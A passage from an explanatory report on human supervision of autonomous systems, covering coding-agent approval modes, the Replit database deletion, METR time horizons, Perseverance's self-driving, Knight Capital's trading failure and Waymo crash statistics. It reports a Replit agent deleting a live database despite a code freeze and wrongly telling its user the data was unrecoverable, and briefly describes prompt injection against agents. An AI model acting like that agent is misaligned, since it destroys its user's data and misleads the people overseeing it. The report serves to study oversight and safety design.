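Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. This is weaker evidence because users chose their own mode, and those who chose auto mode may have been doing different work.

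Simon Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI tools, agrees that auto mode is better than constant prompts but points out that it still let 11% of the dangerous commands through. He worries most about prompt injection, in which somebody hides malicious instructions in a web page or file that the agent reads. In a test that Anthropic commissioned from Trajectory Labs, none of 720 such attacks succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode. Willison wants more independent confirmation, and would rather run agents without access to any data or tools that could do harm. This is sensible where the task allows it, because an agent that can't reach the customer database can't delete it, even if a person or a classifier wrongly approves the command.

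### The Replit deletion and reversibility by design

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, founder of SaaStr, a business community for software companies, was building an application with an AI agent from the company Replit. He had declared a code freeze, which barred the agent from changing anything without his permission. Digital Applied's *Should Your AI Agent Ask First or Act First?* (2026) counts 11 warnings in capital letters. The agent still deleted the live database, which held records on more than a thousand executives, and told Lemkin that he couldn't get the data back, but he recovered it with Replit's restore function.

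The freeze was only an instruction in a conversation, and repeating it didn't remove the agent's ability to delete the database. A permission setting that blocked all changes to live data would have stopped the command regardless of how the agent interpreted Lemkin's warnings.

The restore function turned a disaster into an interruption. Without it, the time to harm would have been the fraction of a second that the deletion took. Other designs lengthen it too:

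| Design | Time to harm after a wrong deletion |
|---|---|
| Live database without a backup | Under a second |
| Deleted records stay hidden for a week before the system erases them | A week |
| Nightly backup, kept for 30 days | 30 days, except for records added since the last backup |
| Agent works on a separate test database | No harm unless someone applies the change to the live one |

Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, apologised and announced that the company would automatically separate test databases from live ones. A separate test system also creates an opportunity for review, because somebody has to decide when to move a change to the live system. Delayed execution creates a similar opportunity. *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* describes an agent that creates pending case notes, which a caseworker can amend before submitting them.

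These designs work only if the agent cannot delete the backups along with the data, and the supervisor can find out what is recoverable without relying on the agent. If Lemkin had believed the agent, he might have given up on data that he could recover in minutes.

Recovery also depends on noticing the error in time. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes several kinds of unintended action by Claude, with minimal impact in the cases found so far. If a company keeps backups and logs for only seven days and discovers such an action after two weeks, it can no longer restore the earlier data or examine what happened. Backups also can't undo a disclosure, so the agent should have access only to the records its task requires, as in a call centre.

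### Agents that ask before important decisions

An agent could also limit its own autonomy. Schulman (2023), a co-founder of OpenAI, proposed in a short talk, *Keeping Humans in the Loop*, that AI systems ask for a person's approval before every consequential action, such as making a large payment or firing an employee. He called this limit, which the AI system would enforce on itself, a "leash". He was thinking of a future in which AI-run companies work much faster than human-run ones and competition pushes people out of decisions.

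To approve an action, the person would have to understand the reasons for it and its costs and benefits, not just click "OK". The system might first have to teach them the background, and might even quiz them. This addresses approval fatigue, since they would have to read the request to pass the quiz.

The 39% rejection rate for plans is some evidence for asking people about a few large decisions instead of many small ones. Claude Code already does a little of this. It asks for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, and on complex tasks it stops to ask more often than people interrupt it. But only 11% of its stops are to request approval or confirmation before an action, while 35%, the largest share, are to offer a choice between approaches. Anthropic warns that Claude may not be stopping at the right moments.

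Schulman described the proposal as deeply flawed. Asking slows the system down, so companies would be under pressure to let it act without asking. He considered regulation a more serious problem. Once governments decide which actions need a person, every profession has a reason to lobby for its own work to be included. His example was the New York subway, which he said still has conductors because their union lobbied for them. Society could then lose many of the benefits of AI while keeping people in jobs that add little safety.

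Schulman's talk doesn't address the agent's own judgement. Like any system that decides when to escalate, the agent won't ask about an action whose importance it doesn't recognise. It also supplies the lesson and the quiz, so if it has misunderstood the situation, even a diligent supervisor may learn the same misunderstanding and still pass the quiz.

Understanding a decision properly also takes time. If each lesson and quiz takes ten minutes, 30 decisions a day would take five hours. This kind of supervision is practical for a few important decisions, provided that someone has made the others reversible.

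### Longer tasks and more agents

The research organisation METR measures how long a task AI agents can complete. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. METR first estimates how long each task takes a human expert, then fits a curve to an agent's results. In its simplest form, the agent's chance of completing a task that takes a person time t is:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

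Here h is the time horizon, the task length at which the agent succeeds half the time, and b determines how quickly the success rate falls as tasks get longer. The horizon describes the difficulty of the work, not how long the agent runs.

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) reported that time horizons on METR's largely software tasks were doubling about every 3.6 months, or growing about tenfold a year. The best public models reached horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, compared with about an hour in March 2025.

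An agent with a 27-hour horizon may still need supervision on shorter tasks. If b is 1, an illustrative value, the agent would succeed 90% of the time on three-hour tasks, but would reach 99% only on tasks of about 16 minutes. At 27 hours, half of the attempts fail, and the reviewer has to find out which ones. If checking takes a tenth of the time a person would need to do the task, the reviewer spends 2.7 hours on each attempt.

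Automatic tests can take over some of this checking, but METR's longest horizons are for tasks where such tests exist. Results were weaker on work that needs judgement. When models designed new AI evaluations, METR's staff considered none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Everyday work may also be harder than benchmark tasks. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026) compared horizons at an 80% success rate and found that estimates based on METR's measurements were 33 times as long as those OpenAI found in its own work. Fithian's *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and found that going from three minutes to 30 was much easier for AI models than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. These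 findings are good reasons not to treat a horizon as the length of time an agent can safely work unsupervised.

Agents also produce text faster than people can read it. Claude Code wrote an average of 2,400 words per turn in the 400,000 sessions, which take ten minutes to read at 240 words a minute. Half of its turns last less than about 45 seconds.

Running several agents at once makes this worse. Suppose each agent needs approval for a command every two minutes, and the developer takes 15 seconds to read each command carefully. Six agents take up 45 seconds of every minute, and eight take up the whole minute. With nine, the queue grows until the developer starts to skim.

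By August 2026, agents at Anthropic worked six hours for every hour an employee worked, according to *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026). Even non-technical staff would need half their working week to read everything their agents wrote. *‘An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention’* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that 80% of the delays in Claude sessions came from agents waiting for a person. This figure probably exaggerates the problem because it counts agents that wait overnight while their users sleep, as Neely (2026) objects in *Human oversight wears out the overseer (Marek Kowalkiewicz)*.

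Anthropic's employees have responded by building tools that monitor their agents. The share of agent sessions spent on such "meta-work", which includes managing other agents and checking their output, rose from 10% to 22% in six months, according to figures Neely cites. A developer with 20 agents may then read one page of alerts instead of 20 logs, but will miss whatever the tool doesn't flag.

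## Mars rovers and automated trading: no person can act in time

Nobody can interrupt a Mars rover in time to stop a mistake, because it is too far away, or a trading program, because it can send thousands of orders before anyone has read the first. People therefore control both mostly in advance, by setting limits that the machine applies without help and choosing what it does when it reaches one.

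### A day's driving on Mars

The distance between Earth and Mars varies from about 55 million to 400 million kilometres, so a radio signal takes between three and 22 minutes each way. NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL), which operates the Perseverance rover, gives the average distance as 225 million kilometres in *NASA's Perseverance Rover Completes First AI-Planned Drive on Mars* (2026), and a signal takes 12.5 minutes to travel that far. At its top speed of 4.2 centimetres a second, Perseverance would reach a rock one metre ahead in 24 seconds. Even when Mars is closest, sending a picture of the rock to Earth and a command to stop back to the rover would take six minutes.

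The signal delay is only a small part of the intervention time. Rankin, Del Sesto and colleagues (2023), in *Perseverance Rapid Traverse Campaign*, describe how the team worked in spring 2022, when the rover drove five kilometres in 31 Martian days, or sols:

1. An analyst reviews the data from the last drive. If there were no serious faults, all the wheels are on the ground and the pictures show no hazard nearby, the analyst gives a "Go" for more driving.
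2. Rover planners choose the exact path for up to the first 30 metres, using pictures from the rover's current position. Beyond that they set waypoints about 120 metres apart and mark areas the rover must keep out of.
3. The team checks the commands with software and sends them to Mars.
4. The rover drives without help, for four hours or so at most. It starts late in the morning, when its motors are warm enough, and stops before the Sun gets low enough to dazzle its cameras.
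5. It sends back its position and new pictures for the next planning shift.

The rover generally has to stand still to communicate, so the team usually learns about a mistake only after the drive has ended. A correction then takes about a day, or up to three days over a weekend, because Friday's plan covers three sols. Once, the planners extended the route each day without knowing where the rover was. The rover drove 700 metres in three sols, a record at the time.

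### How the rover chooses a path

Perseverance steers itself between waypoints with software called ENav, described in *Machine Learning Based Path Planning for Improved Rover Navigation* (Abcouwer, Daftry and colleagues, 2020). Two cameras photograph the ground from slightly different positions, and the software calculates distances from the differences between the pictures. It uses these distances to build a height map centred on the rover, then makes a coarser cost map that gives tilted or rough ground higher scores. Extreme tilts and the planners' keep-out zones score infinity, and ground the rover hasn't photographed yet scores higher than ground already mapped as flat.

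Next, the software evaluates a fixed set of manoeuvres. In the standard version, the rover can turn on the spot in one of 14 ways (including not turning), then drive two three-metre arcs in a row, each chosen from 11 options. That makes 14 × 11 × 11 = 1,694 paths, each reaching about six metres ahead. The software ranks them by driving time, the difficulty of the ground, and the estimated difficulty of getting from the end of the path to the goal.

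Because the ranking doesn't establish that a path is safe, the software runs a second check, called ACE, on the best-ranked paths. ACE finds the highest and lowest ground that each wheel could touch, without predicting exactly where the wheel will rest. It uses these heights to calculate bounds on the rover's tilt, suspension angles and ground clearance. The software rejects a path if any of these could fall outside its limits. It then picks the best-ranked path that passed, and the rover drives only the first metre of it (or the first 30 degrees of a turn), takes new pictures and starts again.

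Because ACE checks the worst case, it rejects some safe paths. In simulations, *Fast Approximate Clearance Evaluation for Rovers with Articulated Suspension Systems* (2018) found that ACE led to less direct routes than an ideal check, which would need far too much computing for a rover. ACE's routes were still straighter than those of the best earlier method, because it lets the rover straddle a rock if there is enough clearance. Perseverance's processor is about as powerful as a late-1990s home computer, and running ACE on all 1,694 paths would take over three minutes. If the software hasn't found a safe path by the end of the current manoeuvre, the rover stops until it has.

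Abcouwer and colleagues also tried using a neural network to predict which ground ACE would reject, so that the software would try better paths first. The network was right about 95% of the time in validation. That error rate would be alarming in a safety check, but here a wrong prediction only wastes computing time, because ACE still has to pass every path before the rover drives it. The same arrangement would suit many other systems where engineers can write a reliable check on the learned component's output.

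By 11 October 2026 Perseverance had driven 45.22 kilometres, further than any other vehicle on another world, and had used autonomous navigation for about 90% of that distance (Gough, 2026, *The Perseverance Rover Reaches Another Milestone*). The older Curiosity rover has driven only about 6% of its distance autonomously (IEEE Spectrum, 2026, *Perseverance Smashes Autonomous Driving Record on Mars*). The 90% figure for Perseverance seems generous. *Roving on the Edge* (Maimone, Verma and colleagues, 2026) gives the same figure, but its breakdown by driving mode shows that, up to December 2025, the rover drove only 75% of the distance in the mode where it detects hazards and steers around them. On another 23% it followed a path sent from Earth. The higher figure may include stretches where the rover mapped the ground but a person had chosen the path.

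### Sand, slopes and featureless ground

ENav measures the shape of the ground but not its material, so soft sand can look like an ideal road. In 2009 the Spirit rover drove into a sand trap and never got out. People therefore have to look for sand in the pictures and mark it as a keep-out zone.

Rover planners sometimes miss loose ground too. In autumn 2024 the team sent Perseverance up a slope of 15 to 20 degrees that looked like ground it had crossed before. The soil was much looser, and the wheels slipped so much that several drives stopped early. The rover could detect this because it tracks features in successive pictures to measure how far it has moved. If the wheels have turned enough for ten metres but the pictures show four, it is slipping. The team eventually got it up the hill by steering towards firmer ground, including by driving backwards and across the slope.

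Later that year the rover reached ground so bland that the tracking software could not find features to track. One 75-metre stretch produced 34 tracking failures, 42% of the mission's total up to December 2025, and the automatic protection ended two drives. For the next drive the planners switched that protection off and instead required one successful measurement every 20 metres. They chose 20 metres because the ground was firm and, according to the design specifications, the rover can still free itself after turning its wheels that far without moving forward. In effect, the planners knew the time to harm, expressed in metres of wheel rotation, and made the rover check itself within that limit.

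### Stopping, safe mode and landing

Almost nothing on Mars moves, so a rover that stops on firm ground is usually as safe a day later as when it stopped. Stopping is more dangerous for a robotaxi in a freeway lane, because other vehicles can hit it. On the third day of a weekend plan in 2022, Perseverance had to pass between two craters that the planners had marked as keep-out zones. It had driven 470 metres since the plan began, and its estimate of its position was so uncertain that no path was sure to miss both zones, so it stopped after 14 metres that day. The team had expected this, and the rover drove 245 metres the next day.

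Position errors are becoming less of a limit. In February 2026 Perseverance worked out its own position by comparing its pictures with a map made from orbit, a task people on Earth previously had to do. The calculation runs on a fast commercial chip with faulty memory, so the rover does it at least twice and accepts the result only if two answers agree, normally to within ten centimetres. This catches random memory errors, but an error in the map could make both answers wrong in the same way.

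Spacecraft use safe mode, a more drastic fallback, after a serious fault. The craft suspends driving and science, keeps itself powered, warm and able to communicate, and waits for instructions. Something similar happened to Perseverance in 2022, when a software bug reset its computer during a drive and left it in standby. The team had to restore some lost information before the rover could drive again, five sols later. The delay disrupted a tight schedule but did no damage.

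A spacecraft landing on Mars can't stop its descent to wait for instructions from Earth. Perseverance entered the atmosphere at almost 20,000 km/h and reached the ground about seven minutes later. Signals took 11 minutes to reach Earth that day, so when controllers learned that the descent had begun, the rover had already been on the ground for about four minutes. It had to find a safe landing site without help, which it did by comparing pictures of the ground with a stored map. During a descent, the only acceptable fallbacks are ones that finish the landing. A rover's software can be much more cautious when it drives, because rejecting a safe path only delays the mission, while rejecting every landing site would end it.

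### Two drives planned by Claude

On 8 and 10 December 2025, Perseverance followed routes that Anthropic's AI model Claude had planned, a job that rover planners on Earth normally do. The rover still used its own navigation to drive between waypoints.

According to Anthropic's *Claude AI Powers NASA's First AI-Planned Mars Rover Drive*, JPL's engineers first gave Claude information from their years of driving rovers. Claude then examined orbital images and slope data and identified features such as boulder fields and sand ripples. It built a path from ten-metre segments, criticised its draft, revised the waypoints, and wrote the commands in Rover Markup Language, a programming language made for Mars rovers.

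The engineers ran the commands through a "digital twin", a virtual copy of the rover, and checked more than 500,000 variables to confirm that the plan would work with the rover's software and to predict hazards. They also reviewed the routes and made minor changes. Ground-level pictures showed the sand ripples on either side of one narrow corridor more clearly, and the engineers split the route there into shorter segments than Claude had. Perseverance then drove 210 metres on the first day and 246 on the second.

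JPL describes the route as created "without the input of human route planners", which is true of the first draft but not of the plan the rover received. Engineers corrected the draft using pictures from the ground. Claude hadn't seen these pictures, so it was unlikely to find the problem by criticising its own work.

Two successful drives are weak evidence of how often Claude would plan a dangerous route. But the test was a sensible place to start, because an AI planner on Earth is easy to supervise even though the rover isn't. The plan has no effect until someone sends it, and if the review takes an extra day, the rover waits. The engineers estimate that Claude would halve the time it takes to plan a route. If they use the time saved to plan more drives, they will have more routes to review and may read them less carefully once nearly all of them are good, as happens with approval prompts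 for coding agents.

### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

Knight Capital was a US broker that handled about a tenth of trading in US-listed shares. On 1 August 2012, its software bought and sold hundreds of millions of shares by mistake. This account comes from the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) investigation, *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013).

The fault was in a program called SMARS, which split each customer's order into smaller ones and sent them to the exchanges. SMARS still contained Power Peg, an old function that Knight had stopped using in 2003. Power Peg originally counted the shares it had traded and stopped when the customer's order was complete. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to another part of the program and didn't test whether Power Peg still worked without it.

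In July 2012 Knight prepared SMARS for a new trading programme at the New York Stock Exchange. The new code was supposed to replace Power Peg, and it reused the flag, or setting, that had once switched Power Peg on. A technician copied the new code to only seven of the eight servers. Knight didn't require a second person to check the work, and nobody noticed the mistake.

The first warnings came at 8:01 on the morning of the launch, an hour and a half before the market opened. An internal system sent staff 97 emails that mentioned SMARS and the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and nobody acted on them.

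When trading began, seven servers handled the new orders correctly. On the eighth, the flag switched on Power Peg, which kept sending orders even after the customers' orders were complete. This happened because the part of Knight's system that recorded completed orders didn't pass that information to SMARS. The server turned 212 customer orders into about four million trades in 154 stocks, an average of nearly 1,500 trades a second.

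Senior staff saw large positions building as soon as the market opened, but they couldn't quickly identify the source because the account holding them also collected shares from elsewhere. The technology team searched for the fault while SMARS continued to trade. In one attempt to fix it, they removed the new code from the seven servers that were working. Those servers still contained Power Peg, so the flag now activated it there too.

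Knight stopped the orders after about 45 minutes. By then it had bought $3.5 billion of shares it didn't want in 80 companies and sold $3.15 billion of shares it didn't own in 74 others. It lost more than $460 million getting out of these positions. It later paid a $12 million penalty. The SEC (2013) called the case its first enforcement action under the market access rule, which requires brokers to control the risks of sending orders to exchanges.

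Knight needed automatic limits because its software traded too fast for anyone to stop the first few thousand trades, but someone could have stopped most of the rest. The loss averaged about $10 million a minute. If it had grown steadily, switching SMARS off after five minutes would have limited it to around $50 million. Knight had no written procedure for such an emergency and no clear guidance on when to disconnect a faulty system from the market, so its staff tried to diagnose the problem first, and the trading lasted 45 minutes.

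### Limits on orders, kill switches and pauses

The market access rule already required automatic limits in 2012. A broker's software has to block orders that would take a customer or the firm over a preset amount of credit or capital, and orders that look erroneous because of their price, their size or because they are duplicates. These are pre-trade limits, so they work before an order reaches the exchange. Knight had several controls, but none of them stopped SMARS:

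| Knight's control | Why it failed |
|---|---|
| Cap on prices more than 9.5% away from the best price in the market | It didn't cover orders received before the opening, such as these 212, and would have allowed any number of orders at normal prices |
| $2 million limit on the account where the unwanted shares collected | Exceeding it didn't block new orders |
| Screen showing the firm's positions | It had no automatic alerts, didn't display the limits, and fell behind when trading was heavy |
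| Position limits for some trading groups | They ignored orders that were still waiting to trade |

The $2 million limit was potentially the most useful. Knight's unwanted positions grew by an average of about $2.5 million a second, so if the limit had been able to block orders, it could have stopped SMARS almost at once. The SEC also suggested comparing the orders that left SMARS with those that entered it. If a program has received 212 orders and sent out a million, it has clearly malfunctioned, even if nobody yet knows why.

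A kill switch cancels a firm's open orders and blocks new ones when a person presses it or when the software detects that trading has passed a limit. The law firm WilmerHale's summary of the case, *Knight Capital Settles Rule 15c3-5 Violations with SEC*, lists among its lessons for other brokers a control that halts a system when it behaves abnormally. Knight had such a control for certain strategies of one trading group, which shut down automatically if they passed their profit-and-loss limits, but not for SMARS.

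A kill switch needs a carefully chosen threshold, because stopping can do harm. Customers' orders go unfilled, and a firm that has bought one stock and was about to sell another to balance the risk is left exposed to that risk. But the firm can usually estimate what a false alarm would cost, and for Knight it would have been tiny compared with the $460 million it lost.

Exchanges have what McDermid, in the University of York essay, calls an automatic off switch for sudden price movements. Under the US thresholds that took effect in 2013, a fall of 7% in the S&P 500 share index from the previous day's close halts all share trading for 15 minutes. A fall of 13% halts it for another 15 minutes, and a fall of 20% ends trading for the day. The first two thresholds don't apply in the last 35 minutes of trading. Falls of 7% halted trading on four days in March 2020.

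A separate mechanism covers individual shares. For most of the day, the shares of large companies can't trade more than 5% above or below their average price over the previous five minutes. If the price is stuck at that limit for 15 seconds, trading in the share pauses for five minutes.

A trading pause stops the harm while people decide what to do. Brokers can check whether one of their programs is faulty, and investors can check whether news explains the price. The exchange collects new orders during the pause, then matches them in an auction at a single price, so nobody gains by reacting a thousandth of a second sooner. Fifteen minutes is plenty of time to cancel a bad order, but it may not be enough to find a bug in a large program.

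The market-wide thresholds would not have stopped Knight. It was buying some stocks and selling others in roughly equal amounts, so its effects on an index would largely have cancelled out. The limits on individual stocks might have paused trading in some of them, since Knight's trades contributed to price moves of over 5% in 75 stocks. But a stock that drifts by 5% over 45 minutes may never trigger a pause, because the five-minute average moves with it. A pause in one stock also doesn't stop the faulty program from trading others or reverse the trades already made.

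### Preparing for failures that nobody can interrupt

Perseverance's team and Knight both relied on work done in advance, but they did it with very different care.

| Preparation | Perseverance | Knight in 2012 |
|---|---|---|
| Limits | The rover stops or chooses another path when it would exceed one | Most only informed people, or didn't cover the failure |
| Tests of changed software | The team runs them on a copy of the rover on Earth | Nobody retested Power Peg after the change in 2005 |
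| Check before use | Simulation of the drive and review by engineers | No second person checked the servers |
| Fallback | Stop and wait for instructions | None for SMARS, which continued to trade |

When Perseverance received new software in August 2025, some of the tests were unfinished because engineers had taken motors from the test rover for another experiment. The team installed the software but kept the untested driving features switched off until the tests were complete. Knight Capital, by contrast, left unused code that could still be switched on in its live servers for nine years.

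Part of the difference is that a cautious broker may lose customers to competitors that are ready when a new trading programme opens. A lost day on Mars is expensive, but Perseverance has no competitors. However, brokers can disconnect a faulty program within seconds of deciding to, while a rover's team can only hope that the rover has already stopped.

Even well-made automatic limits catch only what they measure. ENav measures height and can miss soft sand, while a cap on prices can miss a million unwanted orders at reasonable prices. Engineers can add another limit after each failure, but the next failure may have a different cause. In October 2011, Knight lost nearly $7.5 million when a trading desk mistakenly kept using weekend test data after the market opened on Monday. Knight fixed that system and added the test data to a checklist, but didn't consider whether other systems could also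 send erroneous orders, and ten months later one of them did.

Limits on results are more useful against unexpected faults than limits on particular causes. A cap on the total position would have worked whether the orders came from old code, test data or a typing error, and a rover that measures how far it has actually moved can detect slipping on any kind of ground. These limits take effect only after something has started to go wrong, so designers have to set them low enough to keep the damage acceptable. The rover's limit allowed 20 metres of wheel spin, and the limit on Knight's account could have been $2 million.

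## The evidence and the legal conditions for reducing supervision

A company that removes a supervisor has to show that the system makes fewer errors than were acceptable under supervision, because nobody will be there to correct them. Suppose a firm tolerates one uncorrected serious error per 100,000 calls. If its staff correct 90% of serious errors in time, its AI agent may make one serious error per 10,000 calls. Without the staff, the agent may make only one per 100,000, and showing that takes ten times as many test calls.

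The tests also have to show what the system does without help, which is hard to observe when a person or a safety mechanism intervenes. If a safety driver brakes for a cyclist, nobody knows whether the car would have braked a moment later. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) describes the same problem with automatic safety monitors. Engineers have to reconstruct what would have happened without the intervention, often in a simulation that can itself be wrong.

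### The rule of three

Suppose that a system fails with probability p in each trial, and that the trials are independent. The chance of n trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of p at which such a clean run would have only a 5% chance:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

n · ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, which gives:

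p ≈ 3 / n

Under what statisticians call the rule of three, if reviewers check 3,000 calls and find that the AI agent never disclosed one customer's data to another, the upper bound on the disclosure rate is one in 1,000 calls. A centre that takes 1,000 calls an hour could still be disclosing somebody's data every hour. To lower the bound to one in 100,000, the reviewers would have to check 300,000 calls without finding a disclosure. At six minutes a call, that is 30,000 hours of listening, or a year's work for about 15 people.

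Road deaths are much rarer. *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND report by Kalra and Paddock, starts from the US rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. A self-driving car would have to drive about 275 million miles (three divided by that rate) without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that it is no deadlier than human drivers. A hundred test cars driving day and night at 25 mph would need 12.5 years to cover that distance. If one death occurs along the way, the requirement rises to about 435 million miles. Estimating the death rate to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years with the same hundred cars.

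Kalra and Paddock concluded that test driving alone can't show that a car is safe enough before it goes on sale. Their method is more practical for injuries than for deaths. Injuries are about 70 times as common, so four million miles without one would be enough.

Evidence from before the road tests can reduce the mileage. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, combine the two kinds of evidence. Suppose that an assessor has inspected a car's emergency-stop system and is 90% confident that the car's death rate is at most a hundredth of the human rate. The method then assumes the worst about the other 10%, which is that the car is very slightly deadlier than a human driver. After n miles without a death, the assessor's confidence that the car is at least as safe as human drivers is:

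confidence = θ · e^(−εn) / (θ · e^(−εn) + (1 − θ) · e^(−hn))

Here θ is the confidence before the road tests (90%), h is the human death rate and ε is a hundredth of it. The resulting confidence reaches 95% after about 69 million miles, a quarter of RAND's figure. If the assessor starts at 50% confidence, it takes 273 million miles. The lower mileage is justified only to the extent that the initial confidence is. Zhao and colleagues suggest that this justification could come from simple safety subsystems that don't use machine learning, since engineers can verify those by conventional methods.

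### Updates, new places and shared faults

The rule of three assumes that the failure rate stays the same throughout the trials, but companies update their software often. Waymo's fleet was driving about four million miles a week in early 2026, so a single software version would need about 69 weeks to complete RAND's 275 million miles, and few versions last that long. Koopman, quoted by Streetsblog NYC (2026), warns that a big software change can bring new problems. For example, one release made Waymo's cars drive past stopped school buses, a fault that millions of safe miles with earlier versions had not revealed.

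Most of the software stays the same after an update, so discarding all the earlier evidence each time would be too strict. Zhao and colleagues treat the failure rates before and after a change as two unknowns that are probably related. The assessor then has to justify how closely they are related, which is easier for a corrected map than for a retrained driving model.

A new place can change the failure rate as much as new software can. About 89% of Waymo's driverless miles come from Phoenix, Los Angeles and the San Francisco Bay Area, and none of the cities in its crash analysis gets much snow, so its record is weak evidence of how its cars would perform in a Chicago winter. Similarly, a year of handling parcel queries at a call centre is weak evidence of how well an AI agent will answer questions about mortgages.

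Trials also provide less evidence when they share a cause of failure. Suppose the 3,000 checked calls came in groups of 50, each about a single billing fault or special offer, and the agent treats every call in a group alike. The reviewers have then seen only 60 independent trials, and the upper bound rises from 0.1% to 5%. Robotaxis that run the same software also share causes of failure. When one human driver misreads a row of cones, other drivers usually don't, but Rivers reports that Waymo's November 2026 recalls covered all 4,488 of its cars.

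The records may lack detail. In an example from Salako and Muhammad, a safety monitor makes 50,000 decisions and gets four wrong, twice by intervening needlessly and twice by missing a danger. If the log gives only the total number of failures, an assessor can't tell how many were dangerous. Salako and Muhammad prove that making cautious assumptions about the missing details can still produce a dangerously optimistic result.

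### Waymo's crash record

The largest body of evidence about any driverless system comes from Waymo, whose cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. The company estimates how many crashes average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas. The counts below follow from its published differences and percentages:

| Crashes with | Expected with human drivers | Waymo | Difference |
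|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | about 1,024 | about 183 | 82% fewer |
| An airbag deployed in any vehicle | about 437 | about 80 | 82% fewer |
| A serious injury or death | about 58 | about 3 | 95% fewer |

Waymo counts all its crashes, regardless of fault, from the reports it must file with NHTSA. For human drivers, it uses police records from the counties where it operates and leaves out freeways. It gives more weight to the neighbourhoods where its cars drive most, because crash rates are usually higher in dense areas. It also raises the human injury figure, because NHTSA estimates that people don't report 32% of injury crashes to police. Without this last adjustment, Waymo's cars would still have had about 74% fewer injury crashes than human drivers.

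The best outside check comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which insurers fund. In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) read descriptions of 736 crashes involving highly automated cars from several companies between 2021 and 2024, and judged that a reasonable person would have reported 22% of them to the police. Driverless Waymo cars had 64 of these reportable crashes in about 50 million miles. Their rate was 1.28 per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers, which is 68% lower (95% confidence interval: 60% to 75%).

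Teoh and colleagues found an 81% reduction in injury crashes, almost the same as Waymo's own figure, although they used a different method and did not adjust for unreported crashes by human drivers. This agreement is fairly strong evidence that the reduction is real.

The two analyses agree less well about individual cities. IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) found a 76% reduction in police-reportable crashes in Phoenix but only 35% in San Francisco, where Waymo found its largest reduction in injury crashes, 90%. Part of the gap probably arises because IIHS compared the cars with drivers across the whole urban area, including Oakland, while Waymo compared them with drivers on the busier streets its cars mostly use. In Austin, IIHS found 4% more crashes than with human drivers, but the sample was small.

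About half of the Waymo cars in the 64 crashes were empty. This explains some of the reduction in injuries, since fewer people were at risk, but not the similar reduction in airbag deployments, which Waymo points out don't depend on whether anyone is in the car.

The human average also includes drunk and distracted drivers. Teoh and colleagues consider this a fair comparison with how people actually drive, but caution that beating the average doesn't make a car "safe". Professional drivers might be a harder standard. Impact NYC claims in a report that Waymo's cars have more crashes with serious injuries or deaths than New York's existing for-hire fleet. Miller (2026) rejects the claim in the newsletter Changing Lanes. Waymo knows of no public data that would allow a full comparison with taxi or ride-hailing drivers. Waymo's own figure for serious crashes depends on about three events, so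 a few more would change the rate considerably.

Many of Waymo's remaining crashes seem to be other people's fault. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* reviewed 78 crashes between August 2025 and March 2026 that caused an injury or set off an airbag, and found that a striking number involved serious mistakes by other drivers.

Waymo has driven almost as far as RAND's 275 million miles, but it still considers its mileage too low to compare deaths separately. The results also apply only to Waymo. Other companies don't publish their mileage, as Axios' *Autonomous vehicles' blind spot* (2026) reports, so outsiders can't calculate their crash rates.

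### What crash rates leave out

A car can drive dangerously for a long time without crashing. Koopman's *The Waymo School Bus Problem* reports that Waymo's cars passed stopped school buses dozens of times despite at least two attempts to fix the problem. None of those violations adds to the crash rate unless the car hits something. Waymo also counts only crashes in which something touched its car. It doesn't count a fall by a moped rider who swerves to avoid a Waymo car without touching it, or a collision between two other vehicles trying to get around a stopped Waymo car.

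Crash data also leave out obstruction by stopped vehicles. The California Assembly Transportation Committee's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026) reports that Waymo's cars stopped for two minutes or more 1,593 times during the San Francisco blackout in December 2025. Emergency dispatchers called the company 31 times to get cars moved, and one call was on hold for 53 minutes. If a stationary robotaxi delays a fire engine, someone may die, but the crash data would not include that death.

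The 82% figure measures Waymo's cars and its remote staff together. Every car in the analysis could ask the staff for help, and the results don't separate trips where a car did so from trips where it didn't. Waymo's crash rate therefore reflects any crashes that the staff's advice prevented or caused. Waymo says remote assistance was part of its design from the beginning, and a pedestrian's safety depends on how the cars and staff perform together.

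However, the combined result is weak evidence for reducing the remote staff. Waymo's past record doesn't show what would happen if the company doubled the number of cars per agent and answers took longer. Waymo could test this by replaying old requests in simulation with late or missing answers, or by comparing busy hours with quiet ones. Federal crash reports would be little help because, as Teoh and colleagues complain, they put remote driving and remote assistance in the same category.

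### California's staged permits

*Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment* (2020) describes a circular problem that regulators can't avoid. Only large-scale use can show with confidence that a self-driving car is safe, but large-scale use is hard to justify without that confidence. The usual solution is to start with a small deployment, which limits the damage an unsafe system can do while evidence accumulates.

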